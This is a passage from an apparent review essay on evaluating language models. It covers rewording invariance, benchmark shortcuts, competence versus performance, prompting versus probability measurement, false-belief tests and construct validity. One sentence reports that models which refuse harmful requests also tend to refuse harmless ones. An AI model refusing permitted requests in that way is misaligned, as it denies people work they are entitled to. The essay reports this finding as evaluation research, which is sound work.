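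The improvement didn't extend to long lines. At 256 names and above, the trained model's answers agreed with each other less often than chance would predict. After training, the model gave the same answer to an identical problem 93.7% of the time, up from 64.8%, but to a reworded problem only 73.3% of the time. Training had removed much of the randomness from its errors but left a strong dependence on wording. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the better method in general, since the data and the amount of training differed. Jiang and Zhai also chose to present the run with the higher average invariance on other relations. In a second run, invariance on front/behind was 67.3% instead of 73.3%, though accuracy on the reworded problems was slightly higher, at 76.7%.

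### Shortcuts that survive rewording

An early version of the generator listed the names at the top of each problem in the same order as the line. Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on such problems, scored at least 99% at every length up to 2,048 names. When the list was in random order, the model scored 62% on the original problems and 66% on the reworded ones. Rewording alone had not changed the order of the list, and invariance was 99.9% until Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names as well. They present this as a success for their method, because equivalent presentations can disrupt a cue that nobody has noticed, but the method exposes a shortcut only if the presentations happen to disrupt it.

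Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that another shortcut remains. Every question is about the two ends of the line, so a single statement is enough to answer it. In the example, Mia appears in only one statement, which puts her in front of Tom. A model that has learned that questions are always about the ends can conclude that she is first in line and answer yes without reading about Ivy or Leo. The problem with 1,024 names may therefore test whether a model can find one statement among 1,023, rather than whether it can make 1,023 inference steps.

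The reworded problems in the GPT-5.4 experiment were even easier with up to 1,024 names, because the changes always included the last person's statement and almost never the first person's. A model could usually tell the two ends apart just by checking whether a person's only statement contained "behind" or "in front of". This shortcut stopped working at 2,048 names, which could account for some of the drop.

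Psychologists dealt with the same problem when they tested children. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, describes how Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso challenged Jean Piaget's view that children can't solve ordering problems before about the age of seven. Bryant and Trabasso thought younger children might be forgetting the facts, so they drilled them thoroughly on rods of different lengths, in the pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. Then they asked about B and D, and children as young as four chose correctly. B and D had each been the longer rod in one pair and the shorter in another, whereas A was always longer and E always shorter. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* likewise rules out pairs with an end item as evidence of inference.

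Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, took the same precaution with language models. They described the heights of 11 people in ten statements and asked only about the seven in the middle. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy fell as the distance between the two people being compared grew, while for familiar orderings, such as countries by population, it rose. Step-by-step reasoning helped with the new orderings, and greater distances generally required more of it. Longer chains of inference are therefore harder for most of these models, even in a short text. Jiang and Zhai could measure this effect in longer lines by asking about people in the middle.

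A generator also has to vary the right answer. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 models on chains of if-then rules and found that most were nearly perfect even with 128 steps. But the correct answer to every one of these problems was "True". It was also "True" when they added irrelevant rules, which hurt only some models. In a third set of problems, one premise contradicted the others and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". There the models without special training in reasoning scored almost zero. A program that always answered "True" would produce much the same pattern. (The instructions also didn't tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict.)

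Jiang and Zhai also tested models on if-then rules, with equal numbers of yes and no answers and only small differences between solvable and unsolvable problems. Most of the eight models did well with four rules, but with 32 rules all eight scored within four points of guessing on the original wording. The two tests differ in other ways, including how many conditions a rule can have, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust a test that uses long chains whose answer is always the same.

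### Memory limits and the competence condition

A more basic objection comes from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which Jiang and Zhai adopt. They describe competence as underlying knowledge of a task, and Chomsky assigns limits of memory and attention to performance. Somebody who can order ten people correctly would probably make mistakes with 2,048, but Chomsky wouldn't conclude that the person had stopped knowing what "in front of" means. If competence is knowledge, a model could have it and still fail the condition, so meeting the condition wouldn't be necessary for competence.

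The evidence about people supports this. In Russin and colleagues' study, 40 adults judged new orderings of pictures with all the relevant comparisons on the screen, and they too became less accurate as the distance grew. That doesn't prove they lacked the rule. The language models in the main experiment were also like Chomsky's reader without pencil and paper. When GPT-5.4 could write out its reasoning, nearly all its errors disappeared on problems with up to 1,024 names.

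The effect of rewording is harder to explain by memory limits. Both versions of a problem are about the same length, so a simple limit on how much a model can hold in memory should affect them equally, yet GPT-5.4 scored 94% on one and 65% on the other. However, wording can make the same information harder to process. The two sentences about the mayor, the clerk and the letter contained the same words and reported the same facts, and only one was difficult. A text that keeps switching between "in front of" and "behind" may take more work, and GPT-5.4 wrote about 10% more reasoning for it. The gap shows that the model's success depends on wording, but not whether the model lacks knowledge or has trouble using it.

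Evidence from inside a model could help. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, which Jiang and Zhai wrote earlier with Adam Davies, defines competence by whether a model's answers depend on the right internal information. For example, to choose "are" in "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates", a model should use the fact that the subject is plural and ignore the inserted phrase. The researchers alter the model's internal representation of each property and observe whether its answers change. This definition is closer to Chomsky's idea of competence than one based only on a model's answers.

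In their 2026 paper, Jiang and Zhai found that a simple statistical test could read the correct answer from Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity almost perfectly on original problems with up to 32 names. The model still answered yes to 96% of these problems, so it failed to use information it had. With 256 names, the same kind of test on reworded problems did hardly better than chance at the point in the model where they measured. The model may therefore fail at an earlier stage on long problems than on short ones, though Jiang and Zhai warn that the answer could still be present elsewhere in the model.

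We can only infer their likely reply to the objection from their claims about the method. They say that the method tests whether a model reliably applies a rule, that failures don't reveal their internal cause, and that a model that fails may still have useful reasoning abilities. They could therefore argue that they never meant to measure knowledge apart from its use, and that someone who relies on a model needs correct answers whatever the reason for the wrong ones. This is reasonable, but it uses the educational sense of competence, as Pustejovsky and colleagues did, and not Chomsky's.

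The reply doesn't resolve the problem that the family has no size limit. Every real system can handle only a limited length of text, so every system, and every person, fails the condition at some size. Occasional slips cause failure at much smaller sizes. A model that fails on one pair in a thousand has an 83% chance of at least one failure in the 1,800 pairs of the main experiment. Jiang and Zhai accept that no finite sample can show that a model meets the condition. If a model gets all 200 pairs right at one length, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and the test gives no evidence about the lengths and wordings left out.

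A claim about a limited range avoids these difficulties. With high effort, GPT-5.4 got both versions right in about 99% of pairs with up to 1,024 names, when the changes came in one run and the question was about the ends of the line. A sample can support or refute that claim, and users learn much more from it than from a condition that nothing can meet.

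## Grammar tests that hide what a model knows

Most of the misleading scores discussed so far were too high, but a score can also be too low when the test requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Grammar is useful for studying this error because researchers can test the same knowledge with or without asking the model a question.

### Allowances for people and for machines

Babies aged six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, even though they can't say the word yet. A test that required them to speak would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024) point out in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that developmental psychologists have long argued about cases like this, and that the same problem arises with models.

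Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected a problem: a machine that fails where people succeed may lack the ability, or something superficial may have kept it from showing the ability. Firestone asked for "species-fair" comparisons, which put both sides under similar constraints, and took his examples from programs that classify pictures. Some of these programs confidently label what looks like television static as an animal. The program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person is free to call the picture static, so the mistake may not mean that the program sees nothing like people do. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess which one the machine had picked, people did better than chance. He also recommended giving machines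 human limits, such as poor peripheral vision. Where neither approach works, researchers can design a different task for each side that draws on the same ability.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue that researchers excuse human mistakes as lapses of performance but count a model's mistakes as evidence that it lacks the ability. When linguists did badly on the recipe contest's questions, the natural response was to look for faults in the scoring, and nobody concluded that the linguists can't follow a recipe.

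Millière and Rathkopf call the error "auxiliary oversight" and describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence. The test may impose auxiliary task demands, such as an unfamiliar answer format. The model may be allowed too little computation, as when GPT-5.4 had to answer the ordering problems without writing any reasoning. Or one process inside the model may interfere with another that would have produced the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf also criticize "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's working method because it differs from the one people would use.

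Researchers can also get the human side of the comparison wrong. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring other creatures or machines against an inflated picture of human competence. The potemkin experiments risked this, since they had no human baseline. There is also an opposite bias. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, warn that people, including researchers, are quick to read human traits into a model's output. A researcher who guards against only one of these biases may easily develop the other.

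### How to compare two sentences without asking

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁).

A tester can compare the probabilities a model gives to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The first two words are the same, so only the rest affects the comparison. After "Every child", the model might give "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" 0.001, and then give "studied" 0.002 after "has" and 0.004 after "have". The products are 0.00008 and 0.000004. The grammatical sentence is 20 times as probable, so the tester can mark the pair as correct without ever asking the model to judge grammar.

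A sentence's probability depends on its length and vocabulary as well as its grammaticality. "He don't know" is ungrammatical in standard English but surely more probable than the grammatical "The ocelot yodelled", which uses rarer words. Testers therefore compare minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature under test, so that the effects of length and vocabulary largely cancel out.

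The other method is to show a model both sentences and ask which is better English. To answer, the model has to understand the question, apply its knowledge of grammar to the quoted sentences, and report the result as "1" or "2". Linguists call a judgment about language, as opposed to ordinary use of it, metalinguistic.

By 2023 researchers were drawing broad conclusions from such questions. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge unusual constructions and concluded that it showed "a critical lack of understanding" of even common words. The linguist Roni Katzir asked ChatGPT to compare sentences and argued that language models are poor theories of human language. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether the two methods give the same results.

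### What Hu and Levy found

The study tested six models: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Each model did four tasks. For each task, the study measured probabilities directly and also used three prompts: a simple question, an instruction and a longer question.

| Task | Direct measurement | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
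| Predict a sentence's last word | How probable is "wings" after "four large"? | What word is most likely to come next? |
| Choose the more plausible word | After "The archer released the", is "arrow" or "interview" more probable? | Which of the two words is more likely? |
| Judge a single sentence | Which sentence of a minimal pair is more probable? | Is this a good sentence of English? (asked about each one separately) |
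| Compare two sentences | The same measurement as in the row above | Which is the better English sentence, 1 or 2? |

The prediction task used 384 simple statements about familiar things and 222 items from news articles published in March 2023, after the models' training. The plausibility task had 395 pairs. The two grammar tasks used 735 pairs from two existing collections, covering topics such as agreement, pronouns and centre-embedding.

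Direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every combination of task and model, with exceptions only in the first two tasks. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when Hu and Levy gave it an instruction, and the largest did fairly well with the longer question. The two GPT-3.5 models also did fairly well with that question when choosing between words like "arrow" and "interview". On grammar, all the models that scored above chance did better when one prompt showed both sentences than when each sentence had its own prompt.

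Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed item by item, for example whether the pairs with the biggest difference in probability also got the most confident answers. Agreement was high for some combinations of task and prompt, but it generally weakened as the task moved further from predicting the next word and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer.

Part of the gap in the single-sentence task comes from the scoring. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the grammatical sentence and 0.7 for the ungrammatical one. It answers "Yes" to both questions, so it gets one right and one wrong, the same as guessing. Direct measurement would count the pair as correct, because the result depends only on which number is larger. The two-sentence task is fairer because both methods compare the sentences, and direct measurement still usually did better.

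The models tested are old, and the prompts contained no solved examples, which might have helped. Hu and Levy don't claim that prompting is always worse. It can handle questions that are hard to turn into probabilities, and it lets a model reason in writing. Their main conclusion is that a bad result from a metalinguistic prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge.

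### Weaker models and harder formats

If a test's format is the obstacle, it should hurt some models more than others. Hu and Frank drew this prediction from research on children, who often fail a task at one age but pass a simpler version of it. A weak model that lacked the ability would do equally badly on both versions of a test. If it had the ability but struggled with the format, it would do better on the simpler version, and this gap should shrink as models get larger or train for longer.

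Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetic. Putting the same sum into a story about apples makes the test require reading as well. A test with fewer task demands therefore measures the intended ability more directly, without necessarily being more lenient.

They compared metalinguistic questions with direct measurement on word prediction and grammar. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared writing an answer with choosing one from a fixed set. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer. In the less demanding version, the model only had to assign the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

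In all four areas, the tests with greater demands gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. This pattern is better evidence for hidden ability than a single gap, because the prediction could have failed. But for the reasoning tasks, guessing might produce some of the same pattern. A model that knows nothing will get about half of the two-option questions right and almost none of the open ones, a gap of about 50 points, while a perfect model will have no gap. The grammar task doesn't have this problem, since guessing gives a score of 50% under both methods.

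Models can do better at writing answers than at choosing between them, as they did in one study that Hu and Frank cite. Hu and Frank suggest that this may be because the study's designers deliberately made the wrong options tempting.

### Nested sentences with and without practice

The people in a comparison may also get help that the models don't. Consider this sentence:

*The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty.*

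In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are...", "holds" has to agree with "man", although "cabinets" is closer, and "are" has to agree with "keys", which is even further away. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that language models did worse than chance on the inner verb ("holds") when a phrase like "near the cabinets" separated it from its subject. People also made mistakes, but did better. This looked like a real difference in how people and models handle nested grammar.

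Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that the people, but not the models, had received instructions and training before the test. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), he gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, much less than the people's training. The models then consistently outperformed the people. They also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment. When Lampinen reanalysed the human data, he found that people may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences at first.

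A few example sentences can't teach the rules of English agreement to a system that doesn't already have them, so most of the models' ability must have been there before they saw the examples. The examples could have taught the models which noun to look for in this particular kind of sentence, but the people's training could have taught them the same thing. The original comparison is still useful for showing how models treat such sentences without preparation, but it can't show that people are better at them, because only the people were prepared.

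### Probabilities as competence

Hu and Levy suggest that if a distinction between competence and performance makes sense for a language model, it is natural to treat the probabilities the model assigns to sentences as reflecting its competence, and its answers to prompts as performance. A model could then have the competence to distinguish "Every child have studied" from the correct "Every child has studied" and still fail to report the error when asked.

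Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for models. People can recover from a grammatical error with more time or a pencil, but Katzir argues that extra time and resources "are of no use" to a language model, so its mistakes must be faults in its competence. This is true of a single prediction, which always takes the same calculation, but no longer of models as people use them, since current models can write out their reasoning first. Doing so helped GPT-5.4 greatly with the ordering problems. People in linguistics have also used the distinction to dismiss language models as models of performance only, which Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks may be premature.

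One of Hu and Levy's own results is a problem for their proposal. In a small follow-up, they tested one GPT-3.5 model in Mandarin Chinese. On sentence comparison, its accuracy was 0.6 by direct measurement and 0.8 with prompts. If a model's probabilities represent its competence, this model performed better than its competence allows. Hu and Levy's explanation is that OpenAI had optimized the model for English, so it may have needed some Chinese text before it could score a Chinese sentence properly. That is plausible, but it means that direct measurement can hide knowledge too, because a sentence with no context is an unusual input and handling it is also a task demand.

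It is also hard to say what the human equivalent would be. Linguists usually ask people which sentences they consider grammatical. If their answers are compared with a model's probabilities, the people have had to answer a question and the model has not. Hu and Frank suggest reaction times as a low-demand measure for people, and these would be fairer to compare with probabilities.

### Where Ed thinks his keys are

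False-belief tests, which psychologists use with children, show how much a model's next-word probabilities can depend on one word in the prompt. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 open models short stories in which somebody moves an object. In one, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees her do it in only half of the versions. The story ends with either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "hall" and "study" as the next word. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each and balanced the order in which the places appeared.

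The table shows the percentage of correct choices by four sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, at the end of its main training on text. Each figure is based on 48 versions. The researchers searched the training data for the test stories and found none.

| Parameters | "Goes to get", Ed didn't see | "Goes to get", Ed saw | "Thinks", Ed didn't see | "Thinks", Ed saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
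| 1 billion | 25 | 77 | 29 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 100 | 56 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 90 | 94 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 75 | 98 | 35 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion model usually chose the hall whether or not Ed had seen the move, in 94% of the stories where he hadn't and 81% of those where he had. With "goes to get", the figures were 54% and 10%, so its false-belief score was much lower but its choices depended far more on what Ed saw. The same is true of the 32-billion model, although the 7-billion model shows the reverse. A tester who used only the third column of figures would miss this and conclude that the 13-billion model is better than people at tracking false beliefs, since people got 83% of the false-belief questions right in an earlier study.

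All of these are direct measurements that don't depend on a question or an answer format, but the results still changed with the verb. So a researcher who treats probabilities as a measure of competence has to decide which probabilities to use. The method also gives a model no chance to reason before it completes the sentence, which may put models trained specifically for reasoning at a disadvantage. Those models did especially badly on false beliefs with "goes to get".

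Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that models have learned a real implication of the word "thinks". People who know that Bo went to the store normally say that Alex "knows" it, so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone. To test this, the researchers calculated how one OLMo model's internal activity differed between the two wordings, then added or subtracted that difference while the model read other stories. Adding it to "goes to get" stories made the model better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, so the information in "thinks" was helping to cause the answers.

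*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models and found that both models and people leaned towards attributing false beliefs to others after verbs like "think", with a stronger effect in larger models. This makes it harder to treat the effect as proof that models lack social understanding. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't treat it as proof, and write that learned patterns may help or hinder real reasoning about beliefs. But they would credit a model with such reasoning only if it did equally well on true and false beliefs. Adults also seem to find the true-belief stories slightly harder, so they would fail this standard too if we applied it strictly. Millière and Rathkopf criticize this kind of double standard.

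Van Duijn and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the false-belief study, cite that study for the claim that a model may show competence in its probabilities when it can't answer in the required format. The claim may well be right, but the study scored only probabilities and didn't test the models by having them answer questions. Hu and Levy's experiments support the claim better.

### The use of hidden knowledge

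A practical objection is that most people can't measure these probabilities. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities for those models. The company also stopped letting users get the probabilities of arbitrary words from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Many commercial models don't expose them either, so outside researchers often can't check whether a popular model that fails a grammar question knows the grammar anyway.

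Users also see only what a model writes. If someone asks a chatbot to proofread an essay and it misses the error in "Every child have studied", it doesn't help them that the model assigns the sentence a low probability. But if they ask it to write the essay, its probabilities matter a great deal, because it writes by choosing probable words. A prompted test is therefore a better guide to how well a model proofreads, and a probability test is a better guide to whether its own sentences will be grammatical. Neither use requires deciding which score measures the model's competence.

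The more serious objection is that appealing to hidden competence can excuse any failure. If a program chose between two sentences by tossing a coin, a defender could say that it knows English perfectly and that some unknown obstacle spoils half its answers. No score could refute this. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), who are otherwise sympathetic to crediting models with mental abilities, argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure leaves the case for an ability intact only if some plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than the absence of the ability does.

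To make such an explanation testable, its defender has to name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. Hu and Frank did this when they predicted a larger gap for weaker models. The change that removes the obstacle must not supply the answer, the way the annotations in the recipe contest did. It also should not change the score of a model that is only guessing. The models Lampinen tested also handled deeper nesting than the human experiment had included, which would be hard to explain if the prompt had only given them a pattern to copy.

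The easier test must also be able to return a bad result, because a method that found competence in every model at every stage would be uninformative. Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored OLMo 2 by its probabilities at many points during training. The model did well on grammar very early, but needed at least ten times as much text before it was reliably above chance on the false-belief stories. Evidence from inside a model can also help, and Millière recommends experiments that alter a model's internal processes and observe the effect. Qwen3.5-9B had information that it didn't use on the ordering problems, which is a good reason to suspect an obstacle but doesn't show what the obstacle is.

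The same caution should apply to successes. Anyone who looks for other explanations when a model fails, but doesn't check whether its successes came from shortcuts like word overlap, will overestimate what the model knows.

Grzankowski and colleagues give an example of an excuse that meets the standard. Models had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few longer pieces, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, so the failure may be closer to poor eyesight than to an inability to count. Anyone can check this explanation, because it predicts that the model should do much better if the letters are typed with spaces between them. If it still miscounts, the way it receives words wasn't the main problem, and the model's defenders need another testable explanation.

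## What a benchmark score is evidence for

GPT-4's score of 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is the percentage of its answers that matched the reference answers. People cite such scores as evidence that a model can do school arithmetic, or that it can reason. Each claim goes beyond the score and needs its own support. Psychologists discuss that support under the name of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. They needed the concept because they cannot measure depression or intelligence directly, as they can height. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term in a 1955 paper. Samuel Messick later argued that researchers validate an interpretation of the scores rather than the test itself, so the same test can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

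### From an item to an ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task it sets and the metric that scores the answers. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems with short answers, and the metric is exact match. A claim about reasoning based on a GSM8K score depends on all three.

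| Step | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From item to answer | The model needs the ability to find the answer | It has seen the problem before, or a cue gives the answer away |
| From answer to mark | The scoring rule accepts right answers and no others | The reference answer is wrong, or the program rejects "12.00" for "12" |
| From marks to score | There are enough items to outweigh chance | A two-point lead comes from luck |
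| From score to domain | The items represent the kind of problem in the claim | All the problems have small, convenient numbers |
| From domain to ability | Success depends mainly on the ability | A model reasons correctly but makes a slip in multiplication |

Adding more items makes the third step safer but doesn't help with the others. Bean and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with exams that forbid calculators, such as the American competition AIME. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger ones. For the last step, they suggest letting the model answer GSM8K problems with an expression, such as 44 + 58 + 88, and having a program calculate the result, so that arithmetic mistakes don't lower a score for reasoning. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but want more clarity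 when people claim that it also tests logical reasoning.

### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity, one of the main kinds of evidence, concerns how well a test covers its subject. If readers often ask about reservations and the invented library test has no questions about them, a high score is weak evidence of understanding the library's rules as a whole. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from psychology. A 1982 study compared a well-known depression questionnaire with the nine official criteria for depression. The questionnaire covered six well and two partly, and left out agitation.

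Predictive validity is how well test scores predict performance outside the test. The library could check this by recording how many readers' questions each system answers correctly next month and seeing whether the systems with the best test scores do best.

Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability agree. A system that is good at applying the library's rules should also do well on a test about a town's parking permits. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees less with tests of other abilities. If the library test ranks systems just as a spelling test does, it may be measuring something much more general than the use of rules.

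Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that two mathematics benchmarks should agree with each other, but if they agree just as well with a history quiz, their agreement is not evidence of a separate mathematical ability. In Kearns' data, scores on questions about penguins in a table and questions about coloured objects, which both require looking up attributes in a list, have a correlation of 0.93 across models. Scores on a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars have a correlation of only 0.11.

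### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers provide such evidence. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. GPT-4o mini screened these and kept 522, from which 29 experts chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One expert examined each paper using a standard set of questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

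| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

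About half of the definitions were contested, meaning that researchers use the same word, such as "harmlessness", for different things. Many designers also used convenience sampling, taking whatever items were easily available. The paper says that 12.3% relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" in part, but later gives 27.0% as the total, so the total could be either 27% or 39%.

The paper also reports that 31.2% of benchmarks included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but its appendix shows that most of these were benchmarks the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 benchmarks, or about 5%, compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. Predictive validity is therefore much rarer than the last row of the table suggests. A benchmark could count towards that row if its designer argued that the tasks resemble real ones, without testing whether the scores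 predict anything.

The reviewers found that the claims matched the definition in nearly every paper, but a vague definition is compatible with almost any claim. On 46 papers that two reviewers examined, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

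Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the phenomenon and measure its parts separately. They should control for the task's other demands, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format. They should choose items that represent the whole task, and explain what they changed if they reuse an older dataset. They should check for contamination, report uncertainty, and study whether errors reflect a lack of the ability being tested. They should also explain why the benchmark is a valid measure. Bean and colleagues accept that some of this will be too expensive for some benchmarks, and ask designers to say what they skipped and why.

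### Agreement between benchmarks

Researchers can also look for evidence of validity in the scores themselves. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable or nearly uniform results and calculated how similarly the others ranked the models.

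Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, so the scores gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. But many safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept, such as bias, hardly agreed with one another. A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that those benchmarks are bad.

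Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The effect of the concept disappeared when benchmarks were divided only into those scored by a language model and all others.

They also found individual benchmarks that may measure the wrong thing. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. The method can also support a distinction between two abilities. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse harmless ones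 too, and the two sets of scores clearly needed separate explanations.

### One factor and its explanations

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many test scores. Kearns writes the basic model as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *x* is a list of one system's scores, *f* its levels on the factors, and *e* the errors specific to each test. The numbers in *L*, called loadings, give the strength of the link between each test and each factor. If there is only one factor, the errors are independent and the scores are on a common scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. When all the loadings are 0.8, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.64, whatever the tests are about.

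Studies of language models keep finding one dominant factor:

| Study | Data | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?* | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% |
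| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | 72% |

The first two percentages are shares of all the variation in scores, and the last two are shares of the variation the tests have in common, so the two pairs aren't strictly comparable.

A dominant factor could reflect a general ability that helps with every kind of task, or it could mean that the benchmarks fail to discriminate because they all reward the same thing despite their different titles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws both conclusions from the same result. It calls the factor strong evidence of "general capability" and then describes it as a limitation of current tests. Correlations can't show which explanation is right, since either would produce them.

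The factor could also reflect something that improves separate abilities together. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, but only because both increase with age. Among children of the same age, the correlation should mostly disappear. Larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, so size may similarly produce correlations between tasks when researchers compare models of very different sizes. When Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern.

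Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In a new statistical model that includes size and allows for S-shaped improvement, the dominant factor splits into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But the thesis also reports a version with the S-shaped curve and without size, where the shares are 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve must account for most of the split. Including size gives a better balance between fit and simplicity, but the split is weak evidence that the general factor was only a stand-in for size.

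The choice of tests also affects the result. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of just 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not among the five benchmarks that produced the 90% figure.

### When two checks disagree

Zhu examined four benchmarks of paid work and other practical tasks, along with eight academic and technical ones, to find out whether the practical ones measured something the others did not. Developers rarely publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead of size. Date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the drop could be due to chance.

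The practical benchmarks did not form a separate factor in the structural check. Zhu had decided in advance to accept a second factor only if it was stronger than one that random data would produce, and the second factor was much weaker than that.

The predictive check estimated each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the practical benchmarks, while using three factors instead explained 81%. The gain was small, but larger than chance would easily explain.

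Both results can be right because the checks have different thresholds. A second pattern in the scores may be too weak to count as a factor but still improve predictions slightly. The checks also test different things. Three factors improved predictions of the academic benchmarks at least as much as predictions of the practical ones, so the gain suggests that one number leaves out something about models in general, but not that practical work requires a special ability. Zhu also kept the other three practical benchmarks among the predictors, and the advantage reversed with another family of prediction methods, although those methods fitted the data less well.

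Neither check can replace a theory of the abilities involved. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should first state which abilities they expect to be related and which they expect to be unrelated, then compare the scores with those expectations. Otherwise, a high correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores could reflect either a flaw in the tests or a real property of the models.

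### The case for challenge-based tests

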